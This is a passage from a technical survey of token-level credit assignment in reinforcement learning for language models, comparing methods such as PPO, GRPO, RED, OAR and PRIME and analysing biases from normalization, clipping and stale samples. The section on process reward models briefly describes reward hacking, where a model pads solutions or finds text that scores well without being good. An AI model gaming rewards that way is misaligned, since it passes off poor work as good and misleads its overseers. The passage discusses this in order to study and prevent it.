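Li, Li and colleagues also prove that this kind of shaping leaves every token's exact advantage unchanged, because each value falls by the same potential that the reward adds. So RED would make no difference to PPO with a perfect critic and can help only while the critic is wrong. If the critic predicts zero everywhere and λ is 0, the three tokens get weights of 0, 0 and 0.9 from the single final reward, but +0.3, −0.1 and +0.6 with RED. A critic that already predicted the prefix scores would produce the second set of weights without any token rewards.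 At λ = 1, RED subtracts the prefix score from the final reward as a baseline. RED therefore uses the reward model as an initial critic, and the natural comparison is PPO with a critic that starts as a copy of the reward model.

Chan and colleagues claim the same guarantee for ABC, but their proof has a gap. Their potential Φ at token t is R times the attention on the tokens so far. Both R and the attention weights come from the finished response, so the same prefix can have different potentials depending on what follows. Φ is therefore not a function of the state. The mixed version still preserves the best policy, simply because its rewards for every response add up to R, as before.

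That argument applies to the total reward, but PPO credits each token only with rewards from that point on. Suppose two possible last tokens both lead to a score of 0.9, but the reward model puts half of its attention on the last token in one case and a tenth in the other. If the whole score is split in proportion to attention, the first token gets 0.45 and the second gets 0.09, so the update favours the first although the responses are equally good. Hindsight rewards cause this bias in general, and Shapley values can have it too, because a segment's share depends on the text after it.

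RTO and PRIME avoid this problem, since a token's log-ratio depends only on the token and the text before it. But the ratios add up to a score for the whole response. If DPO training reached its exact optimum, this score would equal the reward behind the preferences minus a constant that depends only on the prompt, and the best policy would not change. With an imperfect ratio, the best policy can change. Suppose a correct response gets 1 from the verifier and −0.3 from the ratio, while a wrong one gets 0 and +0.8. The wrong response then has the higher total, 0.8 to 0.7. PRIME's online training works against such cases, because the verifier labels the wrong response as incorrect and the next update lowers its ratio.

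Shaping theory does not cover OAR, which changes advantages instead of rewards. A weight that depended only on the text before the token would change the speed of learning at that position but not its direction. OAR's weights also depend on the token itself and on the answer. Suppose two tokens each lead to success 60 per cent of the time, and the shared advantage is +0.4 for a correct response and −0.6 for a wrong one. If the first token has a weight of 1.5 in correct responses and 0.5 in wrong ones, its average update is 0.6 × 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = +0.24. If the second token always has a weight of 1, its average update is 0, so the model would learn to prefer the first token even though both are equally good.

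### Reported gains

| Method | Test | Baseline | Baseline result | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Film reviews, GPT-2, reward during training | PPO | 7.21 | 8.32 |
| ABC | Summaries, GPT-J, reward during training | PPO | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| ABC | Dialogue, OpenLLaMA-7B, reward during training | PPO | 5.78 | 6.55 |
| RED | Questions from Nectar, LLaMA-7B, reward | PPO | 1.46 | 3.48 |
| RED | Questions from Nectar, Llama 3 8B, reward | PPO | 3.97 | 5.63 |
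| RED | Questions from Nectar, Qwen2.5-7B, reward | PPO | 4.16 | 4.50 |
| OAR-P | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B, average score | GRPO | 51.3 | 53.7 |
| OAR-P | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average score | GRPO | 57.3 | 59.5 |

Zhong and colleagues report that RTO beat PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard, two tests in which a language model judges the responses. RTO also matched PPO with an eighth of the data.

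Most of these gains are in the reward that training maximizes, which is weak evidence of better responses. In a more independent check, the AlpacaEval 2 judge preferred the ABC dialogue model to the PPO model 69 per cent of the time. RED's results were mixed when GPT-4 compared each Nectar model with the model before reinforcement learning. With LLaMA-7B, the margin of wins over losses was 39 points for RED and 2 for PPO. With Llama 3 it was 13 for RED and 12.5 for PPO. With Qwen2.5 it was 5 for RED and 6.5 for PPO, because RED won more comparisons than PPO but its losses increased by more than its wins.

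The results for ABC did not carry over to another group's tests either. Li, Li and colleagues measured an average reward of −0.43 for ABC on Nectar with LLaMA-7B, well below PPO's 1.46. They suggest that the attention weights misled the model.

RED's results with RLOO are harder to explain. With RED, RLOO's reward rose from −0.08 to 0.25 on Nectar and from 0.202 to 0.205 on summaries. If RLOO adds up the rewards of each response before comparing responses, RED should have no effect, because the prompt's score is the same for every response in the group and cancels. The gain must then come from crediting each token only with later rewards, or from chance differences between runs.

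### Token positions or extra information

He et al. suspect that such gains come more from extra information in the second model than from knowing which tokens to reward. This is more plausible for some methods than others, because some add no information about the response as a whole.

RTO is the method most open to doubt about whether its gains come from token-level rewards. Its DPO model, trained on preference pairs, can score a response differently from the reward model. That extra information could explain a gain over ordinary PPO, wherever in the response the reward is given. Giving the sum of RTO's token rewards at the last token would test this. The same control for PRIME would separate the benefit of rewarding particular tokens from the effect of adding another score. However, PRIME's added score contains no outside information, because its reward network learns from the same labels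 that the model already receives.

ABC and RED keep the total reward fixed, apart from RED's constant for the prompt, so their gains cannot come from judging the whole response better. They may come from rewarding the right tokens, or any reward near the early tokens may make PPO easier to train. Chan and colleagues tested the second possibility with a control that spreads the score evenly over the response, and so has no information about which token mattered. In dialogue the control reached 6.44, a gain over PPO of 0.66 points, compared with 0.77 for ABC. On summaries it matched PPO, and ABC's small lead over both was within the margin of error. Attention clearly mattered only on film reviews, where the even split scored 6.60, below PPO.

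Length may explain part of this. When Chan and colleagues required reviews of 140–160 tokens, PPO with a single final reward became unstable and many runs collapsed, while all the methods with token rewards stayed stable, including the even split. PPO runs that did not collapse generally did about as well as those on short reviews. With λ at 0.95, the early tokens of such a long response get almost no learning signal until the critic is accurate. Spreading the reward across tokens fixes this, but a higher λ might too. Chan and colleagues did not search widely over settings, and they acknowledge that some settings might have kept the PPO runs stable.

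A noise test in *RED* supports the same conclusion. Li, Li and colleagues added random noise to each token's reward and adjusted the last one to keep the total fixed. Even when the noise was as large as the spread of the rewards, RED beat PPO with a single final reward. They present this as robustness, but it also means that a quite inaccurate division of the reward among tokens was enough to beat PPO. A run with noise alone would show whether the division mattered at all.

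OAR provides the best evidence that token positions matter. It adds no reward and no second model, and its token weights average 1 in each response. Li, Kang and colleagues compared it with two other ways of weighting tokens.

| Weights on the shared advantage | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (GRPO) | 51.3 | 57.3 |
| Random | 51.1 | 56.8 |
| By the model's uncertainty at each token | 52.5 | 57.9 |
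| By influence on the answer, OAR-G | 53.2 | 59.2 |
| By influence on the answer, OAR-P | 53.7 | 59.5 |

Random weights didn't help, so OAR's gain doesn't come from uneven weights alone. Weights based on uncertainty, which ignore the answer, achieved half of OAR-P's gain with one model and about a quarter with the other. Li, Kang and colleagues also replaced single tokens in correct solutions with the model's second choice and let the model finish with greedy decoding. Some replacements made the answer wrong, and both versions of OAR identified more of those tokens than uncertainty did. However, OAR's gain is small, at about two points, and the averages have no error ranges. Random weights also lowered scores by at most half a point, so GRPO evidently tolerates much error in how it distributes credit.

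### Objections to process reward models

A process reward model scores each reasoning step instead of each token. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues listed such models among their unsuccessful attempts for three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Checking whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels are unreliable and human labels don't scale. A learned step scorer leads to reward hacking, in which the model finds text that scores well without being good, and retraining the scorer complicates the process. They found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

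Log-ratio rewards answer the first objection, since they do not require dividing a response into steps, and they weaken the second. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trained a log-ratio model on response-level labels alone and used it to judge solutions to MATH problems. The model beat a strong baseline that learned from automatically generated step labels, with less than 1/38 of the training data. Adding those step labels brought no further improvement, apparently because they contained little that the model had not already learned from the outcomes. But Guo and colleagues did not dispute the use of process rewards to judge finished solutions, so this result is weaker evidence about training. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several other ways to avoid step labels. One of them, FreePRM, labels steps according to whether the final answer was right, which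 is crude when a failed solution contains good steps.

Reward hacking is the hardest objection to answer. PRIME retrains its reward network on every batch, so a trick that produces wrong answers soon loses its reward. This works only where labels are easy to get, as in mathematics, and it again requires training a second network.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* also describes PURE, a method based on the view that much of the problem comes from adding up step rewards. If a scorer gives 0.5 to any plausible step, ten empty steps earn 5, while a correct answer earns only 1. Summing also lets one step with a mistakenly high score raise the value of every step before it. PURE instead values a step by the lowest reward still to come, so padding a solution cannot raise its value.

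Potential-based shaping is another remedy. Some step scorers use sampled continuations to estimate the chance of success. That estimate is a value, so giving it as a reward at every step counts the same progress many times. Potential-based shaping rewards only the change in value, so ten empty steps add nothing. Errors in the scorer can still slow or misdirect learning for a time, but they no longer make a padded wrong solution the one with the highest reward.

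## Whether the theorem covers the algorithms as they are run

He and colleagues conclude from their theorem that developers can treat the training algorithm as a black box and focus on the score. In one of their examples, a model plays a doctor and questions a patient. The score is mainly the probability of the correct diagnosis, minus penalties for superfluous, repeated and irrelevant questions. The developer doesn't tell the algorithm which questions were penalized.

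The theorem is about a formula, though, and the advice is about programs. A program follows the formula only if it meets four conditions:

- The responses come from the same model that the program is updating.
- Each token's weight contains the whole observed reward, minus a baseline that does not depend on the token being judged.
- The program scales all tokens by the same number, whatever the prompt, the outcome or the length of the response.
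- The program does not leave out tokens for reasons connected with the outcome.

RLOO and ReMax meet these conditions in their original form. PPO doesn't meet them when λ is below 1, because it replaces part of the reward with predictions. GRPO doesn't meet them because it scales its updates differently for different prompts and response lengths. If a program uses a batch of responses for several updates, none of the four algorithms meets them, because every update after the first trains on samples from an older model.

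### Bootstrapping and discounting

When λ is below 1, the critic's errors can bias PPO's average gradient. He and colleagues call this "self-referential bias". It comes from errors that differ between the possible next tokens. If the critic overrates all of them by the same amount, the error cancels out of the average gradient, as a baseline does.

In the percentage example, suppose the critic has learned how hard the question is but not which multiplier is better, so it predicts 0.6 whether the multiplier is 0.15 or 1.5, and keeps predicting 0.6 to the end. With λ = 0, the multiplier gets a weight of zero in every response, and the model never learns to prefer 0.15. With λ = 0.95, the outcome affects the multiplier's weight, but over a few hundred tokens the effect shrinks to almost nothing.

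A discount factor γ below 1 changes which responses training favours. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.37 if it comes 100 tokens later and 0.13 if it comes 200 tokens later. Suppose a short solution takes 100 more tokens and succeeds 50% of the time, while a careful one takes 200 and succeeds 90% of the time. Their discounted values are 0.18 and 0.12, so training favours the less reliable solution. The usual γ of 1 avoids this.

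### Dividing by the standard deviation

He and colleagues write that normalizing advantages leaves the expected gradient unchanged and amounts to rescaling the learning rate. That is roughly true if a program divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, but GRPO divides by a different number for each prompt.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the effect for rewards of 0 and 1. If k of the G responses to a prompt are correct, GRPO's update for that prompt is

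g = σ(s̄₊ − s̄₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

where s̄₊ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct responses, s̄₋ is the same average over the wrong ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Without the division, the factor in front is σ² instead of σ. The direction is the same in both cases, and only the size of the step changes. In a large group σ approaches √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate on the prompt.

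| Success rate | Step without the division | Step with the division | Factor added by the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1/16 | 0.059 | 0.24 | 4.1 |

The division therefore gives the harder prompt about twice as much extra weight as the easier one. The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that the model solves 15 times in 16 gets the same extra weight as the harder prompt.

With this weighting, GRPO no longer maximizes the average success rate. In large groups it maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to earlier work by Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Both averages rise with p, so a model that solved every prompt would maximize both. But they can rank updates differently when prompts compete for the same parameters. Suppose an update raises the success rate on the harder prompt in the table by 0.02 and lowers it on the other by 0.03.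 The average success rate falls, but GRPO's objective rises, because 4.1 × 0.02 is more than 2 × 0.03.

Group size also changes how GRPO weights prompts, whereas RLOO's average update is the same for any group size. With groups of eight, a prompt that the model solves 5 per cent of the time gets only 54 per cent of the average GRPO update it would get with large groups. Reaching 95 per cent takes 69 responses for that prompt, but 11 for one the model solves half the time. A developer who shrinks the groups to save compute also shifts learning away from the hardest prompts.

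Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates. They calculated that the division raises the share of the gradient from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent. They also simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each reduced to a single adjustable probability. GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, while the version without the division stalled on them. If the prompts share no parameters, as the set-up suggests, the simulation can show how favouring hard prompts helps those prompts, but not what other prompts lose.

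*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) uses a simplified model of the policy to defend the division as an adaptive step size. Both this defense and the criticism can be right, because when prompts share parameters, a larger step for one prompt also gives that prompt more weight. Papers also differ on noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's update on a prompt and shows that this bound grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks. Shen and colleagues, however, list higher gradient variance as a drawback of Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops both the division and the averaging over length.

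*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports the only direct measurement, a small experiment that trained a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. Dropping both normalizations gave accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, compared with 0.526 for a standard run. The gap between these runs and the standard one is about as large as the difference between the two runs themselves, and 80 steps are too few to rule out an effect later in training.

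### Averaging over length

GRPO averages the loss within each response before averaging across responses, so a token in a 100-token response gets ten times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response with the same advantage. Shen and colleagues point out that long wrong responses therefore get a smaller penalty per token than short wrong ones.

The bias can even make a wrong response more probable. Suppose the model's first token decides which of three responses it will write, and the baseline is the true success rate of ½. The table gives the average gradient for the logit of each first token.

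| Response | Probability | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | ½ | +0.25 | +0.00081 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | ¼ | −0.125 | −0.00097 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | ¼ | −0.125 | +0.00016 |

With averaging, the update lowers the probability of the short wrong response so much that some of the lost probability goes to the long wrong one. This happens on average over all possible samples, so a larger batch does not help.

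Dividing every response by the same constant fixes this, since it only rescales the learning rate. Dividing by the total number of tokens in the group, as the GRPO variant CISPO does, fixes it only partly. Tokens in the same group then count equally, but a prompt that needs long responses counts for less than one that needs short ones.

In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect at a larger scale. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 4,096 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 32,768 tokens, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. Adding length averaging to a plain policy gradient left training stable but lowered the scores.

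### Samples from an older model

Generating long responses is slow, so programs often split one large batch into several updates. After the first update, the remaining responses come from a model that no longer exists. The exact correction multiplies the reward by the policy ratio of the whole response:

∇J = E[ W R Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ], with W = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T

Here the average is over responses from the older model, and each ρₜ is the policy ratio of one token. PPO and GRPO simplify this by multiplying each token's gradient term by only that token's ratio.

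The earlier example of two choices that must both be right shows the difference when an update raises the probability of each right choice from 0.5 to 0.6. The true gradient for the second choice is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, while token ratios give 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12. The token's own ratio corrects for the change in the second choice, but the formula still uses the old probability of 0.5 for the first.

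Zheng and colleagues explain when the shortcut is acceptable. They write each token's ratio as 1 + δₜ, where δₜ is small, and multiply out the product:

W = (1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)…(1 + δ_T) ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T

The approximation drops every term that multiplies two or more of the δs. Replacing W with this sum in the expected reward and taking the gradient gives exactly the token-wise formula, so the token-level objective is a first-order approximation to the response-level one. Its accuracy depends on both the length of the response and the change per token.

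| Ratio of each of 1,000 tokens | Exact product | First-order approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0001 | 1.105 | 1.100 |
| 1.001 | 2.72 | 2.00 |

A 0.1% change per token is enough to make the approximation poor. In real responses, some ratios are above 1 and others below, so the errors partly cancel.

Pang and Jin (2025), in *On the Theory and Practice of GRPO*, are less concerned about old samples. They show that GRPO's update is close to the gradient at the older model, plus errors from the change in the model since then, the group statistics and clipping. A gradient a few steps out of date still points in roughly the right direction. They tested this by removing the ratios and making four updates per batch with gradients from the older model. The results were about as good as GRPO's, though the test covered only one small model and one pass through the data.

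### When the sampling and training systems disagree

Using each batch only once doesn't guarantee that the samples come from the model being trained. One software system usually generates the responses and another computes the gradients. Rounding differences, like those that can disturb replayed continuations, make the two systems assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even when the parameters are identical.

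The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A rounding difference can switch a token to another sub-network and change its probability sharply. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes policy ratios of about 900, which occur if the sampling system gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training system gives it 0.9. The paper prints these two numbers the other way round, which would make the ratio about 0.001. If the response failed, PPO's clipping does not limit the ratio, because PPO uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, which in this case is the unclipped one, so the token enters the update at 900 times its normal weight.

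Zheng and colleagues split each token's ratio into two factors:

- **Mismatch:** the older model's probability in the training system, divided by its probability in the sampling system.
- **Staleness:** the current model's probability divided by the older model's, both in the training system.

A program that computes only the staleness factor gets a ratio of exactly 1 on a fresh batch, so it doesn't correct for the mismatch. Zheng and colleagues tested the mismatch factor under harsh conditions, sampling with 8-bit numbers and training with 16-bit numbers. On fresh samples, a plain policy gradient that included the factor was the most stable method and scored best. Without the factor, training soon collapsed.

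Pang and Jin dropped their ratios without harm, but in their case the ratios measured only staleness over four updates. The runs that collapsed used a much larger model that switches between sub-networks, very long responses, and lower-precision arithmetic in the sampling system, all of which make the product of the ratios drift further from 1.

Zheng and colleagues also split each batch into two, four or eight updates. Training then needed both clipping and Routing Replay, which makes the training system reuse the sub-networks chosen earlier. Runs with two or four updates per batch collapsed early if either was missing. Routing Replay introduces bias because it trains the model with sub-networks that might not otherwise have been chosen. It brought no gain on fresh samples.

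These experiments cover only shared advantages. Zheng and colleagues left out PPO with a critic because they found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to build reliable value models in a general and scalable way.

### Clipping

Clipping removes different gradient terms depending on the outcome, so it changes the average gradient. The terms it removes also depend on how probable the token was. Qi and colleagues give the example of a rare token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio of new to old probability is 100, so clipping blocks any further increase, even though the probability has risen by only about one percentage point. A common token can fall 19 points, from 0.99 to 0.80, without being clipped, because its ratio of 0.81 is still above the usual lower limit of 0.8.

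They tested whether this slows learning by lifting the limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1. A 1.7-billion-parameter model then learned markedly faster than with standard clipping, and it did best when they lifted both the upper and lower limits. When they lifted only the lower limit, the model improved quickly at first, but then its outputs lost their variety and its rewards fell.

Removing the limits for all tokens, however, can destabilise training. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable algorithm should eventually solve them all. Training with a policy gradient that used token ratios and no limits collapsed, even at a very low learning rate. To find the cause, they blocked only those updates in failed responses where a token's probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. This affected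 at most 0.5 per cent of updates and kept training stable, even though it biased the gradient away from the formula.

Qi and colleagues' own method, DPPO, limits the change in probability instead of the ratio. It was stable in this test, while Zheng and colleagues' algorithm, MiniRL, collapsed. MiniRL measures change from the older model's probability in the training system, and Qi and colleagues blame this starting point for the collapse. DPPO starts from the probability in the sampling system, and it also collapsed when they switched it to MiniRL's starting point. They also found that capping large ratios made training collapse sooner, although Zheng and colleagues cap theirs at 5 and report stable runs. On a 30-billion-parameter model, DPPO without Routing Replay beat other methods that used it. Researchers therefore agree that long runs with reused samples need some limit on the updates,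 but they disagree about which limit to use.

### Ratios for the whole response

Using the exact product W would remove the first-order approximation. Pang and Jin do this in TIC-GRPO, which gives all tokens of a response the same ratio and clips it. But the product gets noisier as responses get longer. If each token's ratio varies independently by about 5 per cent, a typical deviation multiplies or divides the product by about 5 for a 1,000-token response and by about 150 for a 10,000-token response, so a few responses can dominate the batch. At 1,000 tokens, roughly nine in ten responses would also have a product outside the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

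In Pang and Jin's experiment, which again used one small model, TIC-GRPO's rewards rose faster than GRPO's, especially early on. Their theory does not predict this advantage, because their convergence theorems give the same bound for both algorithms.

GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), an earlier method from the same Qwen team as MiniRL, tames the product by taking its T-th root. The result is the geometric mean of the token ratios. This keeps the weight close to 1 but makes the correction depend on length. If every token has a ratio of 1.001, the exact product is 1.105 for 100 tokens and 2.72 for 1,000, while GSPO's weight is 1.001 for both. *VESPO* (2026) criticizes GSPO for treating such responses alike, and *ReSPO* (2026) describes what the root does to the samples. For responses of length T, the weighted samples behave as if they came from a mixture proportional to

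μ(y)^(1 − 1/T) × π(y)^(1/T)

where μ is the older model and π the current one. At 1,000 tokens the current model's exponent is one thousandth, so the weights correct for almost none of the change. Both papers propose functions of W that shrink extreme values without using the length. These are biased too, and *ReSPO* presents the bias as a deliberate price for lower variance.

### How the possible error grows with length

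An update that looks good under the first-order approximation could still make the model worse. Qi and colleagues prove a limit on how far the two can differ. Let D be the largest change in the model's next-token probabilities after any partial response, measured as half the sum of the absolute changes, and let ξ be the largest possible size of the reward. The true improvement is at least the first-order estimate minus

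2ξ T(T − 1) D²

The error can grow with the square of the length because a change at one token alters the situation for every token after it.

This limit is too loose to be useful for long responses. For 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, Li, Liu and colleagues calculate a possible error of 1,677, though the reward cannot exceed 1. At that divergence, the limit is below 1 only for responses of up to 100 tokens. They also derive tighter limits. One grows with T^1.5 and gives 35.0, and others grow in proportion to T and give 8.2 or 4.1 under further assumptions about the total divergence. They call the result the first "non-vacuous" guarantee for long responses, but even 4.1 exceeds the largest possible reward. The divergence would have to be 35 times smaller for the T^1.5 limit to fall below 1. Training can still succeed without a guarantee, because these limits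 describe the worst case.

All of these tighter limits depend on the largest divergence at any token. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore propose discarding a whole response if a single token exceeds a threshold, since dropping only that token would leave the two models just as far apart. In their runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, PPO's clipping made training less stable, while discarding whole responses kept it stable. They acknowledge that discarding responses doesn't produce the guarantee. The guarantee requires the divergence to stay below the threshold everywhere, and no response would be discarded if it did.

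Discarding responses also introduces a new bias against long ones. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, 99 per cent of 100-token responses are kept but only 37 per cent of 10,000-token responses are, so Li, Liu and colleagues propose length-neutral versions. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead keeps the response and blocks individual tokens. Its method adds up the divergence so far and tightens the limit for the next token when the total exceeds the amount allowed. It gives more weight to divergence at early tokens because more text depends on them.

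### What is left of the black-box advice

| Algorithm | Unbiased form | Usual departures | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | λ = 1, no discount, one update on fresh samples | λ of 0.9 to 0.95; clipping and several updates per batch | Reward fell as λ fell (Ahmadian and colleagues); clipping made an 8B model less stable when the systems disagreed (Li, Liu and colleagues, using GRPO) |
| GRPO | No division by the standard deviation, a constant in place of the length, one update on fresh samples | Both normalizations; clipping and several updates per batch | Dropping both normalizations made no clear difference at 1B (*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*); length averaging lowered scores at 30B (Zheng and colleagues, using MiniRL) |
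| RLOO | The original form, on fresh samples | Clipping and several updates per batch, borrowed from PPO | Not measured separately in these papers |
| ReMax | The original form, on fresh samples | Clipping and several updates per batch, borrowed from PPO | Not measured separately in these papers |

"Fresh samples" in the table also means the program corrects for any mismatch between the sampling and training systems. Leaving out this correction had the largest effect in any of these experiments and can affect all four algorithms.

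The advice to improve the score still holds, because the unbiased forms of the algorithms will, on average, make the faults that the score penalizes less probable. But GRPO is a clear counterexample to the advice to treat the algorithm as a black box. It magnifies small differences in reward, so a deduction of 0.1 for one repeated question can count as much as a complete failure if the other responses in the group all earn full marks.

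Averaging over length can reverse the intended order of penalties. Suppose a failed consultation of 500 tokens has an advantage of −0.5, and another of 1,000 tokens has −0.6 because it also contains superfluous questions. The penalties per token are 0.001 and 0.0006, so the worse consultation is penalized less per token. Anyone who designs a reward as He and colleagues suggest needs to know how the algorithm rescales it.

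Most of these faults are not reasons to use token-level credit. A program that estimates the value of every prefix still has to correct for old samples, and PPO with perfect token advantages would have the same mismatch between systems. Only the choice of λ concerns credit assignment, because a low λ allows a critic to separate one token's contribution from the rest of the response.

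## How a shared advantage can still favour some tokens over others

GRPO, RLOO and ReMax give every token in a response the same weight, but a training step does not change every token's probability by the same amount. The tokens share the model's parameters, so an update for one token also changes the probabilities of others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* that this partly provides token-level credit assignment. They hypothesise that updates for tokens common to good and bad responses offset each other, while updates for tokens more typical of good responses remain.

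### Four answers to the percentage question

Suppose the model answers the percentage question four times. Three responses use the multiplier 0.15. Two of these reach the right answer, and the third contains a mistake at the end. The fourth response uses 1.5 and is wrong. GRPO then gives each correct response an advantage of +1 and each incorrect response an advantage of −1.

| Token | Responses that contain it | Sum of its weights |
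|---|---|---|
| Opening words | All four | 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 0.15 | Both successes, one failure | 1 + 1 − 1 = +1 |
| 1.5 | One failure | −1 |
| 12, the right answer | Both successes | 1 + 1 = +2 |

The opening words get no net update. The token 0.15 becomes more probable, even though its weight in one response was −1.

The same sum works for any feature of a response. Let mᵢ be how strongly the gradient of response i points along the feature, which in this example is simply whether the token occurs. The update that survives along the feature is

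S = Σᵢ Aᵢmᵢ = Σᵢ Aᵢ(mᵢ − m̄)

where m̄ is the group's average of mᵢ. Subtracting m̄ changes nothing because the advantages sum to zero. The right-hand side is the group size times the covariance between the feature and the advantage. For 0.15, the values of m are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75, so S = 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.

RLOO's advantages also sum to zero within a group, so its updates to the opening words that the responses share cancel out too. ReMax's advantages usually don't sum to zero. If the greedy response fails, ReMax's weights are +1, +1, 0 and 0, so the shared opening words get a net weight of +2, which is noise that only more samples can remove.

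*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), however, describes GRPO as not distinguishing between tokens within a response, because its gradient is each response's advantage times the sum of that response's token gradients. The two descriptions are compatible because differences between tokens appear only when the program adds up the gradients from several responses.

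The sums in the percentage example are exact because each repeated token follows identical text and so has the same gradient term. More generally, Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that when several responses begin with the same text, GRPO behaves as if it scored that text by the average reward of those responses. In the example, responses with 0.15 have an average reward of ⅔, compared with ½ for the group, so each of the three occurrences effectively has an advantage of (⅔ − ½)/½ = ⅓. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss that weights all tokens in the group equally.

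Sullivan and Koller report that shared beginnings were common when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of 6 and 36. They consider it a defect that the opening of a successful response can get a negative advantage. But if responses with that opening usually do worse than average, the opening's exact token advantage would be negative too.

### Tokens that move against their weight

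Exact overlap ends at the first token where two responses differ. After that, updates can cancel only if the model treats similar positions in similar ways. For a small training step, Cheng and colleagues approximate the change in the log-probability of token j as

Δlog pⱼ ≈ (η/N) [ Aⱼ‖gⱼ‖² + Σₖ Aₖ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩ ]

where η is the learning rate, N is the number of tokens in the batch, g is a token's gradient term, and the sum runs over all the other tokens. The product ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩ is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. The first term comes from the token's own weight and the second from everything else in the batch.

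To find out which tokens affect each other, they look at the gradient of the network's last layer. There, two occurrences of the same token interact in proportion to

(1 − pⱼ)(1 − pₖ)

times the similarity of the model's internal states at the two positions. If the model gave both occurrences a probability of 0.5, this factor is 0.25. At 0.99 it is 0.0001. Strong interactions should therefore occur mostly between identical tokens that the model was unsure about.

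Cheng and colleagues expect different tokens to interact weakly, but rival choices at the same point interact more strongly. In the percentage example, the factor is +1/9 between two occurrences of 0.15 and −4/9 between 0.15 and 1.5. Penalizing the wrong multiplier is therefore an effective way to promote the right one.

They measured how often such interactions override a token's own weight. They trained three Qwen models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO on mathematics problems, sampling eight responses to each of 128 prompts, and compared every token's probability before and after a single step. For nearly half of the tokens, the probability moved in the opposite direction to the sign of the response's advantage, an effect they call token flipping. The proportions of tokens that rose and fell in probability were similar in successful and failed responses. This pattern largely disappeared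 when they trained on successful responses alone. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar effect for whole responses in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. Under GRPO, the likelihood of correct responses sometimes barely rises or even falls.

Token flipping alone doesn't show that credit goes to the right tokens, since a random update would also move half of the probabilities the wrong way. The count includes any change in log-probability above one millionth, so many of the flips may be tiny.

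A masking test gives better evidence that the predicted interactions exist. Cheng and colleagues removed selected tokens from the loss, repeated the update, and checked how this changed the probability of another token. The boost rate is the share of cases in which the removed tokens had been raising that probability. It was about 50 per cent for random tokens and about 75 per cent for identical tokens that the model was unsure about.

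The test used plain gradient descent because the first step of Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps little more than the sign of each parameter's gradient. The interactions could therefore differ in size in ordinary training. The last-layer approximation is also rough. Updating only that layer moved about 70 per cent of tokens in the same direction as a full update, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

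### Whether the surviving updates favour useful tokens

If cancellation removes what good and bad responses share, including failed responses in training should reduce the update on routine text. Cheng and colleagues trained the same saved model on the same batch, using either the successful responses alone or all the responses. When they used only successes, the largest share of the increase in log-probability went to template tokens such as symbols and determiners. When they included failures, more of the increase went to nouns, verbs and conjunctions.

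They also estimated the value of individual tokens by sampling 256 continuations from just after each token and 256 from just before it. Tokens whose probability had risen had a higher value on average than tokens whose probability had fallen, in both successful and failed responses. The difference grew when they raised the batch size from 16 to 96 and the number of responses per prompt from one to eight.

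This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, but the difference is measured in thousandths, while the estimate for one token can have a standard error of about 0.04 or more. The result therefore holds for averages over many tokens and doesn't mean that GRPO reliably identifies the decisive token in a given response.

Cheng and colleagues then tried to improve training by preserving the cancellation. Training software often splits a batch by token count, which can put responses to the same prompt into different updates. If the first update contained both successes from the percentage example but only one of the failures, the opening words would get a net +1. A later update would subtract that 1, but the model would have changed by then.

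Their first remedy keeps all responses to a prompt in the same update. The second delays the update until the batch has enough successes and failures, and discards some of the surplus. The table shows average percentage accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

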